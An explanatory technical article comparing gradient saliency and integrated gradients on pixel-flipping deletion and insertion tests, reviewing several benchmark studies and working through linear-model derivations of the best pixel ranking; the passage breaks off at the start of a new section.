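# Why gradient saliency can outscore integrated gradients on pixel-flipping tests

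## Gradients, integrated gradients and the pixel-flipping test

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number that represents how much it mattered to that output. For images, the parts are pixels, and the numbers form a map the size of the image, usually called a heatmap or saliency map. A doctor might use one to check whether a diagnosis rests on the lesion or on a scanner artefact.

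Dozens of such methods exist, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The true importance of each pixel is unknown, so researchers compare methods indirectly. The most common way is pixel flipping, which means altering the pixels that a method ranks highest and measuring how the model's output changes. These tests regularly compare gradient saliency, which needs one derivative per pixel value, with integrated gradients (IG), which adds up derivatives along a path and has a much stronger theoretical basis.

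### The classifier and its score

An image classifier is a function that takes in pixel values and puts out one number for each class it knows. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels, and with three colour channels that makes about 150,000 input values. Write $x$ for the whole list and $x_i$ for one entry. The last layer of the network gives each class $c$ a raw score $z_c(x)$, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

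$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}$$

The class score $f(x)$ can be either the logit or the probability, but a class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. Take two classes with logits 2 and 0, where the first has probability 0.88. If a change to the image raises the second logit to 2, that probability falls to 0.5 although the first logit has not changed. This difference matters in practice because studies mix the two. For example, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) computes attribution maps for the logit and then tests them on the probability.

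### Four attribution methods

The signed gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to each input value:

$$G_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Backpropagation computes all of these derivatives in one backward pass through the network. They are the coefficients of the best linear approximation to the model near $x$. A slight increase in $x_i$ raises the score if $G_i$ is positive and lowers it if $G_i$ is negative.

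Gradient saliency keeps the size and drops the sign:

$$S_i(x) = |G_i(x)|$$

For a colour image, the three channel values must still be combined into one number per pixel. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, take a norm over the channels, such as the largest absolute value of the three, and note that this discards the direction of change. Sources define "saliency" differently. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of a widely used attribution library, introduces it as the gradient and adds that the absolute value can represent importance. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, use the word for the signed gradient.

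Gradient×Input multiplies the signed gradient by the input value itself:

$$GI_i(x) = x_i \, G_i(x)$$

The reason for multiplying the gradient by the input comes from linear models. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the gradient with respect to $x_i$ is the weight $w_i$, and the product $w_i x_i$ is what $x_i$ adds to the output.

IG needs a second image, the attribution baseline $x'$, which is meant to stand for the absence of content. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used an all-black image for object recognition. The method moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each input value has travelled:

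$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For a deep network nobody can solve this integral by hand, so software replaces it with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points on the line:

$$IG_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

In code, this is a loop that blends the two images in proportion $k/m$, computes the gradient at each blend, and adds it to a running total. The code then divides the total by $m$ and multiplies it by the difference between the images. With a single step and a baseline of zeros, the result is Gradient×Input.

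Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral. The exact attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, so they suggest comparing the sum of the computed attributions with this difference and increasing $m$ if the two are too far apart.

In the toy example from "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", a model has one input and the output $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The input is 2 and the baseline is 0. With five steps, the sum uses the points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, where the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 0.8. This should equal the difference in output between the input and the baseline, which is 1, so it falls short by 0.2. With 25 steps, the sum comes to 0.96.

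### The case for integrated gradients

The same toy model was the main argument for inventing IG. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so the gradient is zero and gradient saliency gives the input no importance, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that real networks flatten out in the same way, and that gradients therefore tend to highlight irrelevant features. IG gives the input credit because its path includes the earlier region where the function slopes. It satisfies the axioms of Sensitivity, Implementation Invariance, Linearity, Completeness and symmetry preservation, while plain gradients fail the first. IG was also expected to produce less noisy maps. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) reports that, across consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, a network's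 gradient changed far more quickly than its prediction. A map based on the gradient at one point shares this instability, and averaging over a path should reduce it. IG also distributes an actual change in the score, whereas the gradient describes only an infinitesimal one. It was therefore reasonable to expect IG to be the more faithful method, meaning that its maps would better reflect what the model's output depends on.

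The price is computation. Gradient saliency takes one gradient evaluation per image and IG takes one for every step.

### Pixel flipping

The name "pixel-flipping" comes from black-and-white images, where changing a pixel meant flipping it from black to white or from white to black. Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the idea to colour images and small patches. The general procedure is as follows.

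1. Compute the attribution map for an image and a class.
2. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
3. Overwrite the pixel at the top of the ranking, or the top batch, with a replacement value.
4. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the class score.
5. Move on to the next pixels in the ranking, leaving the earlier ones overwritten, and repeat until a set share of the image is gone.
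6. Do the same for many images and average the results.

Step 1 ranks the pixels once, on the intact image, and the ranking stays fixed throughout. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones the model relies on, the score should fall sharply early on.

The details of the test vary a good deal. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a version that alters one pixel at a time, setting it to zero or to a random value. Samek, Binder and colleagues replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random values and stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image. They ran this on 5,040 images from each of three datasets and repeated it ten times to even out the randomness. Gradient saliency came last of the three families of methods tested, and on one dataset it did worse than a random ordering of the patches. IG did not yet exist, so the test could not compare the two, but the results gave no reason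 to prefer the plain gradient.

Most later work reports two scores from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed, highest-ranked first. Lower is better. The insertion score is the area under the same kind of curve as pixels are restored to an image emptied of its content, again highest-ranked first. Higher is better, because the probability should rise quickly.

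Suppose the classifier gives an intact photograph of a goldfish a probability of 0.9. After a third of the pixels are gone it gives 0.5, after two thirds 0.2, and 0.1 once every pixel has its replacement value. The area under this curve is the sum of three strips, each a third wide and as high as the average of its two ends:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{0.9+0.5}{2} + \tfrac{0.5+0.2}{2} + \tfrac{0.2+0.1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15) = 0.40$$

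A worse map of the same photograph might produce 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, for a deletion score of 0.63. Both curves begin and end at the same height because every ranking starts with the intact image and ends with the fully overwritten one, so two methods can score differently only if they rank the pixels differently.

Insertion works the same way. If the probability climbs through 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 as pixels return, the area is 0.57.

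Studies calculate scores differently, which makes their tables easy to misread. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the strips above. Picard and colleagues add up the scores after each step without dividing, and they use the logit, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues use the probability. Samek, Binder and colleagues measure the area over the curve as the average drop from the starting score, so higher is better. For the first goldfish curve, the drops are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, with an average of 0.475. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, which would give about 0.17 for the goldfish. Comparing deletion scores across papers is therefore not very informative, but the order of the methods within one test is.

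### Two meanings of "baseline"

Step 3 of the procedure needs a replacement value, and no choice is neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion, since a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, because on a plain canvas the outline of the restored region can look like an object. They warned that a classifier may mistake an oval patch for a balloon.

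Many authors, including Picard and colleagues in their title, call this replacement value the "baseline". Sundararajan and colleagues use the same word for the image from which IG starts. The person running a comparison chooses the two separately. The attribution baseline is part of the IG formula and affects the ranking before the test begins, while gradient saliency has no such baseline. The replacement value is part of the test itself and applies to every method being compared.

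Reference points for attribution and replacement values for pixel flipping are easier to confuse because many of the same candidates are used for both. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the mean of the data, a sample from the training set and a blurred copy of the input as common reference points, and all but the training sample are also common replacement values. "Zero" is ambiguous too, because the shade it represents depends on how the software scales the pixels. Kavak and Wachinger use a scale from −1 to 1, so black is −1 and zero is mid-grey.

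In these experiments, the standard form of IG starts from black, while the test replaces removed pixels with the average colour of the training images. Suppose that in some channel black is −1 and the average is −0.1. A pixel with the average value lies 0.9 above black, so IG can give it a large attribution, but the test leaves its value unchanged when it replaces the pixel. IG must give a black pixel zero attribution because it equals the attribution baseline, but the test shifts its value by 0.9.

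The mismatch also weakens the link between completeness and the test. If the attribution baseline and the fully overwritten image were the same, and the attribution and the test used the same class score, the IG values would sum to exactly the drop from the first point of the deletion curve to the last. When one image is black and the other is the average colour, the IG values sum to a different change in score from the one the test measures.

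In Kavak and Wachinger's results, averaged over three datasets and two classifiers, gradient saliency scores 0.346 on insertion, where higher is better, and IG from a black baseline scores 0.277. On deletion, where lower is better, IG is only slightly ahead, at 0.264 against 0.280. Why does IG, which satisfies the axioms, gain so little on deletion and lose on insertion to a method that ignores both the baseline and the sign of the gradient?

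## What comparisons of the two methods have found

Gradient saliency led on insertion when averaged over six experiments, but it did not win all of them. Kavak and Wachinger ran the experiments to test whether generative image models improve IG, and they included gradient saliency and IG from a black baseline as points of reference. The scores for each experiment, listed in their appendix, vary far more than one would expect from the averages.

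### Six experiments on photographs

The benchmark uses three sets of photographs and two networks. Kavak and Wachinger took one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 40 from each of the 37 cat and dog breeds in Oxford-IIIT Pet, and ten from each of the 102 kinds of flower in Flowers-102. They kept only images that the network classified correctly. One network, ResNet-50, is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters all over the image. The other, PVT-v2-B2, is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and combines information across them.

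For both deletion and insertion, Kavak and Wachinger worked through the ranking in 100 steps of about 500 pixels and recorded the probability of the correct class. For IG they used Captum's implementation with 100 points on the path.

The scores were summed over the three colour channels to give one number per pixel. Gradient saliency used absolute values, so a pixel with a large negative gradient ranks near the top. Integrated gradients (IG) kept the signs, so a pixel with a large negative attribution ranks at the bottom.

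| Images | Network | Deletion (lower is better): gradient saliency | Deletion: signed gradient | Deletion: IG | Insertion (higher is better): gradient saliency | Insertion: signed gradient | Insertion: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.1243 | 0.1072 | 0.1226 | 0.1615 | 0.1055 | 0.1264 |
| ImageNet | PVT-v2-B2 | 0.3534 | 0.3399 | 0.3440 | 0.3051 | 0.3223 | 0.3677 |
| Pets | ResNet-50 | 0.1970 | 0.1793 | 0.1942 | 0.3962 | 0.1766 | 0.1869 |
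| Pets | PVT-v2-B2 | 0.4683 | 0.5239 | 0.5569 | 0.6369 | 0.4813 | 0.5624 |
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 0.1210 | 0.0925 | 0.0917 | 0.2210 | 0.0932 | 0.0964 |
| Flowers | PVT-v2-B2 | 0.4165 | 0.2784 | 0.2724 | 0.3533 | 0.2866 | 0.3215 |
| Mean | | 0.2801 | 0.2535 | 0.2636 | 0.3457 | 0.2443 | 0.2769 |

On deletion, IG does better than gradient saliency in five of the six settings, but in three of those its lead is below 0.01. The two large gaps are both on PVT-v2-B2, where IG leads by 0.144 on the flowers and gradient saliency leads by 0.089 on the pets. IG has the better average across all six settings, but without the PVT-v2-B2 flowers setting, gradient saliency would have the lower (better) mean, 0.253 against 0.262.

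Gradient saliency scores higher than IG on insertion in five settings, by 0.032 to 0.209. The exception is ImageNet with PVT-v2-B2, where IG leads by 0.063. On pets and flowers with ResNet-50, gradient saliency scores more than twice as high as IG and has the highest insertion score of any method in the benchmark. It beats a version of IG that averages over 16 random-noise baselines, although that version has the best insertion score overall.

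The two scores are more closely related than they look. Because Kavak and Wachinger gave missing pixels the training images' average colour in both tests, removing the top 30% of a ranking produces exactly the same image as restoring the bottom 70%. If $R$ is a ranking and $\bar R$ is the same ranking upside down, then

$$\text{deletion}(R) = \text{insertion}(\bar R)$$

Insertion minus deletion therefore measures how much better a ranking does than its reverse. For IG from black, the difference averages 0.013 and stays between −0.007 and 0.049 in every setting, so restoring the pixels that IG ranks highest brings the probability back hardly any sooner than restoring those it ranks lowest. Gradient saliency averages 0.066 but varies much more. It reaches 0.199 on pets with ResNet-50 and is negative for PVT-v2-B2 on ImageNet (−0.048) and on flowers (−0.063), where the reversed ranking would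 have done better. The signed gradient averages −0.009, while IG with the 16 noise baselines reaches 0.368. By this measure, gradient saliency beats IG from black in four of the six settings, but both rankings are weak.

Kavak and Wachinger also report three other measures of faithfulness. Faithfulness Correlation picks random sets of input values, about 5% of the total, and correlates the sum of their attributions with the drop in the model's output when they are replaced. IG scores higher in all six settings, but both methods' averages are close to zero, at 0.024 for IG and 0.006 for gradient saliency. The other two measures sort the input values into 48 groups by attribution and check whether groups with higher attributions have larger effects. Gradient saliency has the better average on both, with 0.252 against 0.203 on Monotonicity Correlation and 0.188 against 0.158 on Faithfulness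 Estimate, though IG is ahead on both for the flowers.

None of these gaps between gradient saliency and IG has been tested for significance. Kavak and Wachinger ran paired t-tests, corrected for the number of tests, but only on the pairs of methods that bore on their hypotheses about baselines and paths. The insertion gaps on ResNet-50 are large and each is averaged over at least 1,000 images, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain them. The deletion gaps on the same network are only 0.002 and 0.003, so it is safest to treat them as ties.

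### Pixel flipping with confidence intervals

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts several attribution methods as a two-player game, includes both methods as baselines and gives confidence intervals. The evaluation uses Quantus, a software library of tests for explanations, on 565 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and three networks: ResNet-50, the older convolutional network VGG-16, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. A further experiment uses ViT-B/16 on 2,743 pairs of image and object class from Pascal VOC 2012, another photograph collection.

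Unlike Kavak and Wachinger's test, this one records the logit rather than the probability, replaces removed pixels with the image's own mean, and covers only the beginning of the curve. Each step removes about 1% of the image, and the score is the area under the first 5 or 20 points, rescaled to give roughly the average logit over those points. The most important difference is that the evaluation takes the absolute value of every map before ranking the pixels, so IG loses its signs and pixels with large negative attributions rank at the top along with the large positive ones.

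The gradient map takes the largest absolute gradient among the three colour channels, and IG uses a black image as its baseline. IG had a small advantage because its number of steps was chosen using 50 separate images, while the gradient has nothing to tune. The table shows IG with the number of steps that did best on faithfulness. Lower scores are better in every column. The last two columns are for Selectivity, a variant that removes patches of 39 by 39 pixels and uses the whole curve.

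| Network and images | First 5%: gradient saliency | First 5%: IG | First 20%: gradient saliency | First 20%: IG | Patches: gradient saliency | Patches: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 6.33 | 6.28 | 5.91 | 5.82 | 5.027 | 4.952 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 14.47 | 15.39 | 10.96 | 11.89 | 6.470 | 6.438 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 8.45 | 8.37 | 8.08 | 7.93 | 6.033 | 5.712 |
| ViT-B/16, Pascal VOC | 3.45 | 3.44 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 2.316 | 2.279 |

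On ResNet-50, the 95% confidence interval at the 20% cut-off runs from 5.78 to 6.04 for the gradient and from 5.68 to 5.95 for IG, so each score lies inside the other's interval. The same is true on Pascal VOC. This makes a large difference unlikely but does not prove the methods equal. Both methods explain the same photographs, some of which have high logits whatever the ranking. A paired test, which compares the two scores image by image, would cancel out that variation and might detect a smaller gap. *Playing the Network Backward* uses paired tests only to compare each method with the best one in its column.

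Gradient saliency does clearly better only on VGG-16. Its score at the 20% cut-off is 0.93 (about 8%) lower than IG's, and IG's score of 11.89 is well above the gradient's interval of 10.55 to 11.37. The gap is almost the same at the 5% cut-off, but it disappears with patches, where IG is ahead by 0.03. On ViT-B/16, IG has a small lead on single pixels and a more convincing one on patches, where its score of 5.712 is below the gradient's interval of 5.905 to 6.154.

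These differences are small compared with the gap between either method and the best one, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. It scores 4.43 on ResNet-50, 7.89 on VGG-16 and 6.12 on ViT-B/16.

The paper's other tests also gave mixed results. IG maps were more stable. When only small random noise was added to the image, the largest change in the map was 7% to 17% smaller for IG than for the gradient. This supports the expectation that averaging along a path reduces noise, but both methods' maps still changed by more than their own size. IG also put a larger share of its attribution on the object in the ImageNet photographs. For example, the share was 0.550 for IG and 0.522 for the gradient on VGG-16, the network where IG lost at pixel flipping.

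Gradient saliency did better than integrated gradients (IG) on a check that replaces the trained weights of nearly the whole network with random ones. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change completely, so the rank correlation between the maps before and after should be near zero. It was 0.013 for gradient saliency and 0.207 for IG on VGG-16, 0.148 and 0.277 on ResNet-50, and −0.003 and 0.272 on ViT-B/16.

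Quantus can also keep the signs of attribution values. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the same pixel-flipping metric with the absolute value turned off. This doesn't affect gradient saliency, which has no negative values, but it can completely change IG's ranking of pixels. A study that reports "Quantus pixel flipping" without stating this setting has not specified which version of IG it tested.

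### Tiny images with a known answer

The scores above only approximate a comparison of Captum's Saliency with zero-baseline IG in Quantus, because IG started from black rather than zeros. In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) started IG from zeros, with 50 steps, but on a much smaller problem, with 8-by-8-pixel images, a 234-parameter network, and classes that differ in a four-pixel shape like a Tetris piece. Because Katakam knows which four pixels carry the signal, he or she can compare the pixel-flipping scores with the right answer. Katakam describes all the maps as non-negative, so IG has again lost its signs.

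The two methods nearly tie on three of the four tasks. When the shape makes its pixels brighter, gradient saliency scores 0.466 on deletion and 0.635 on insertion, against 0.463 and 0.636 for IG. In the task where the shape multiplies the background and the one where it appears in a random place and orientation, the scores also differ by at most 0.003. In the fourth task, where the class depends on a combination of pixel values and no pixel is informative alone, IG is ahead by 0.015 on both scores. Katakam does not test any of these differences for significance.

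On these images, pixel-flipping scores are a poor guide to which method has found the signal, because the two methods can score nearly the same while their maps highlight very different pixels. In the task with the moving shape, both methods have a deletion score of 0.455, but the top-ranked pixel belongs to the shape in 97% of cases for IG and 77% for gradient saliency. The IG map also overlaps with the shape more than twice as well (0.540 against 0.225). In the multiplication task, the top-ranked pixel is on the shape in 30% of cases for gradient saliency and 10% for IG, even though IG has slightly better deletion and insertion scores.

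Katakam also tested a larger network, ResNet-18, on 500 computer-generated scenes of metal and rubber objects. Both methods and a random map scored 0.479 on deletion and 0.503 on insertion, so the test did not distinguish between them. The IG map took 132 milliseconds per image to compute, and the gradient map took 11.

### Older results and tests with retraining

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) reports two tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a different method did best on each. The first test removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so a good map should leave the output almost unchanged. IG did best on this test. The paper suggests that this is because MNIST pixels are either black or white and removed pixels turn black, and adds that its ImageNet experiments lack this feature. The second test, digit flipping, removes pixels to make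 the network mistake one digit for another. A version of the paper's own method did best on this test, ahead of both plain gradients and IG.

In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues found that IG had by far the steepest initial fall of the methods they tested with pixel flipping, but that its curve then levelled off while the others kept falling. A test that stops early could therefore favour IG. The scores in *Playing the Network Backward* show little sign of this effect when IG is compared with gradient saliency. On ResNet-50, IG leads by 0.05 at the 5% cut-off and by 0.09 at 20%, and on VGG-16 it trails by about the same amount at both cut-offs. However, those scores come from unsigned maps, and a signed IG ranking might behave differently.

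Two other tests change what happens after pixels are removed. ROAR ("remove and retrain") also removes the highest-ranked pixels from the training images, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how far its accuracy falls. ROAD ("remove and debias") keeps the original network but fills the gaps so that the outline of the removed area is harder to detect, since the outline alone can reveal the class. Either test could in principle reverse the order of gradient saliency and IG, because the network no longer receives the same altered images as in ordinary pixel flipping.

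*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies ROAR to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ROAD to ImageNet. The paper's new variant of IG has the best ROAR score of the methods compared. That result does not show how standard IG ranks against gradient saliency, so it remains unclear whether the insertion lead in Kavak and Wachinger's results would hold under retraining or debiased removal.

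### What the wins for gradient saliency have in common

Gradient saliency's clear wins are more often on insertion than on deletion, and mostly on convolutional networks. Across Kavak and Wachinger's three datasets, its insertion lead averages 0.123 on ResNet-50 but only 0.015 on the transformer PVT-v2-B2. Its one clear win in *Playing the Network Backward* is also on a convolutional network, VGG-16. Network type cannot be the whole explanation, though, because integrated gradients is slightly ahead on ResNet-50 in that paper, and gradient saliency's largest deletion win is on a transformer.

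Gradient saliency's clear wins are all against integrated gradients (IG) with a black baseline. IG with 16 noise baselines has better average scores than gradient saliency on both deletion (0.090) and insertion (0.458), so the results are evidence about the black attribution baseline as much as about IG.

Sign may matter even more. Kavak and Wachinger compare a gradient without signs to an IG map with signs. When the gradient keeps its sign, it loses its lead on insertion and falls behind IG in all six settings. On pets with ResNet-50, its score drops from 0.396 to 0.177, just below IG's 0.187. Keeping the sign usually helps on deletion, where the signed gradient beats the unsigned one in five settings and beats IG in four, by 0.004 to 0.033.

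*Playing the Network Backward* and Katakam's study also take the absolute value of IG, and most of the gaps between the two methods nearly disappear. But those studies also use different networks and images, and neither measures insertion on photographs. Kavak and Wachinger do measure it, but they don't report scores for the absolute value of IG, so it is impossible to tell how much of gradient saliency's largest advantage comes from using the gradient at a single point and how much from ignoring its sign.

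## Sensitivity, contribution and sign: which order lowers the score fastest

A linear model lets us separate these causes. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so averaging the gradient along a path gives the same values as computing it once at the image. Gradient saliency and IG can then differ only because IG multiplies the gradient by the image minus its attribution baseline, and because gradient saliency drops the sign. For a linear model, we can also derive the best possible ranking and check which method produces it.

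### The best order when pixels go to a fixed value

Take a class score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with $d$ pixels and one value per pixel. Flipping pixel $i$ changes its value from $x_i$ to a replacement value $r_i$, which lowers the score by

$$c_i = w_i (x_i - r_i)$$

This drop is the same whichever pixels have gone before. If the test flips the pixels in the order $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_d$, the score after $k$ flips is $f(x)$ minus the first $k$ drops. Adding up the scores after every flip gives

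$$D = d\,f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d - j + 1)\, c_{u_j}$$

The first drop counts $d$ times, because it lowers every point on the curve from then on, and the last drop counts once. $D$ is therefore smallest when the largest drop comes first, then the second largest, and so on. If a ranking puts a pixel with a small drop directly before one with a larger drop, swapping the two lowers one point on the curve and leaves the rest unchanged. Repeating such swaps puts the pixels in descending order of $c_i$.

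This order also makes every point on the curve as low as possible, since no other set of $k$ pixels has a larger combined drop than the top $k$. It is therefore still the best order if the test stops after 20% of the image. It is also the best order for the probability in a two-class model, where the probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, which is also linear.

If the replacement value is zero, the drop is $w_i x_i$, which is what Gradient×Input computes. IG with a zero baseline gives the same value, because the average gradient on the path is $w_i$ and the feature changes by $x_i$. Both methods therefore give an optimal order here, while the signed gradient generally does not because it gives only $w_i$.

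The weight $w_i$ is a sensitivity, the rate at which the score changes as the pixel changes. It is the same for bright and dark pixels. The contribution also depends on how far the pixel is from a stated reference value. Replacing pixels with a fixed value tests contributions, so ranking by sensitivity can put pixels in the wrong order when their distances from that value differ.

For example, take two pixels with $w = (2, 1)$, $x = (0.2, 0.9)$ and $b = 0$, so the score starts at 1.3. The first pixel has the larger weight but is nearly black, so it contributes only 0.4, while the second contributes 0.9. Ranking by signed gradient flips the first pixel first, and the score drops to 0.9 and then to 0, for a sum of 0.9. Ranking by IG flips the second pixel first, and the score drops to 0.4 and then to 0, for a sum of 0.4.

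### The best order when the test adds noise

Some versions of the test add random noise to a pixel instead of replacing it. If the noise has mean $\mu$, flipping pixel $i$ changes a linear score by $\mu w_i$ on average, which depends on the pixel's weight but not its original value. The signed gradient gives this weight directly, whereas IG and Gradient×Input multiply it by $x_i$, which is irrelevant here.

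Picard and colleagues used these two cases to argue that the choice of replacement decides which attribution method wins, even for a linear model. Their first proposition is that Gradient×Input, IG, occlusion and RISE are all optimal when pixels are replaced by zero. Occlusion and RISE query the model without using gradients. Occlusion removes one pixel at a time and records the drop in score, while RISE averages the score over random masks that leave the pixel visible. On a linear model, occlusion gives $w_i x_i$ and RISE gives half of that plus the same constant for every pixel, so all four methods rank the pixels identically.

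In their second proposition, they claim that the signed gradient is optimal for noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as is SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image and gives the same weights on a linear model. The order is backwards. The noise has a mean of ½, so flipping pixel $i$ adds $w_i/2$ to the logit on average. To keep the curve low, the test should start with the most negative weight and finish with the most positive one. The published proof puts the largest weight first, which gives the highest possible expected deletion score.

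In the proof for zero replacement, Picard and colleagues leave out a minus sign. Removing a pixel subtracts $w_i x_i$ from the score, but their sum adds it. They still conclude correctly that the largest product should come first. In the proof for noise, the plus sign is correct because noise adds $w_i/2$, but they wrongly conclude that the largest value should again come first. That would be right for noise between −1 and 0, which lowers the logit by $w_i/2$ on average.

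The two-pixel model shows all three cases. Scores for noise are averages over many draws.

| What a flip does to the pixel | Scores if pixel 1 goes first | Sum | Scores if pixel 2 goes first | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it with zero | 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 0.4, 0 | **0.4** |
| Adds noise between 0 and 1 | 2.3, 2.8 | 5.1 | 1.8, 2.8 | **4.6** |
| Adds noise between −1 and 0 | 0.3, −0.2 | **0.1** | 0.8, −0.2 | 0.6 |

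The signed gradient flips pixel 1 first, which is best only in the last row.

Picard and colleagues also make a smaller error in their formula for IG. They give the attribution on a linear model as $\tfrac{1}{2} w_i x_i$ because they pick up an extra factor of $\alpha$ when they differentiate along the path. The correct value is $w_i x_i$, since the gradient is $w_i at every point of the path$. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to $f(x) - f(0) = w \cdot x$, but theirs add up to half of that. Halving every value leaves the ranking unchanged, so the first proposition still holds.

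Their main point still holds after these corrections. The best ranking for a linear model depends on how the test alters pixels, and a test can favour sensitivities or contributions without anyone intending it. Their claim that the methods optimal for deletion are also optimal for insertion holds too, once the direction of the noise case is corrected. But the "Saliency" in the propositions is $w_i$ with its sign, whereas most software computes gradient saliency as $|w_i|$, and none of the propositions shows that $|w_i|$ is a good ranking.

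Sensitivity and contribution can differ even more when the model is nonlinear. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* calls them local and global importance and gives an example with two inputs. The output is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1.5, 1.5), the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. But IG from zero attributes 2.5 to $x_1$ and 3.5 to $x_2$, because two thirds of its path lies in the region where $x_2$ has the larger weight. At (4, 4), the sensitivities are the same, but the attributions are 10 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$.

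A pixel-flipping test on this function could support either ranking or neither. At (1.5, 1.5), lowering $x_1$ by 0.4 reduces the output by 1.2, while lowering $x_2$ by the same amount reduces it by 0.4, which supports the gradient's ranking. Setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero, so the two rankings tie. The proof that IG is optimal assumes that flipping a given pixel always lowers the output by the same amount, but in this function the drop depends on the size of the change and on the other input.

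### What happens when the sign goes

Every weight in the two-pixel model was positive, so taking absolute values would have changed nothing. Real classifiers also have pixels that count against a class, so the next model has four pixels, one with a negative weight. Again, $b = 0$ and the test replaces pixels with zero.

| Pixel | Weight $w_i$ | Value $x_i$ | Contribution $w_i x_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
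| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The contributions add up to the starting score of 0.6. Signed IG removes pixel 3 first, because it has the largest positive contribution, and pixel 2 last. Absolute IG removes pixel 2 first, because its contribution of −1.0 has the largest absolute value.

| Ranking | Order of pixels | Score after flip 1 | Flip 2 | Flip 3 | Flip 4 | Sum (lower is better) |
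|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed IG | 3, 4, 1, 2 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Signed gradient | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Gradient saliency | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Absolute IG | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.6 |

Signed IG gives the lowest sum that any ranking can reach, but ranking by the absolute value of IG gives the highest sum of the four methods. Unsigned IG flips pixel 2 first, and because this is the only pixel lowering the score, the score rises from 0.6 to 1.6. Gradient saliency flips pixel 2 one step later, since that pixel has only the second-largest weight. A random order would give a sum of 0.9 on average, so both unsigned rankings do worse than chance.

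Gradient saliency beats IG in this example if both maps are unsigned, or if the signed gradient is compared with absolute IG. It loses if IG keeps its signs. The model, image and test are the same in every row, so the result depends entirely on how the maps were processed before the pixels were ranked. Other weights and pixel values could put absolute IG ahead of gradient saliency, but no method can beat signed IG with a zero baseline when the model is linear and flipped pixels are set to zero.

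The insertion scores for these rankings are 4.4, 3.7, 0.4 and −0.2, in the same order as the table. This is no coincidence. For a linear score, if both tests use the same replacement values, the deletion and insertion sums always add up to a fixed number,

$$D + I = d\,\big(f(x) + f(r)\big)$$

which here is $4 \times 0.6 = 2.4$. A ranking that gains on one test must gain equally on the other. Kavak and Wachinger's results break this rule: dropping the sign of the gradient usually made deletion worse and insertion better. A linear score cannot behave like that, so the explanation for the insertion lead must involve some curvature, either in the network or in the step from logits to probabilities.

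### When size is the right guide

The absolute gradient gives the best order in one simple case, which depends on that last step. Picard and colleagues do not consider this case, and the derivation below is original.

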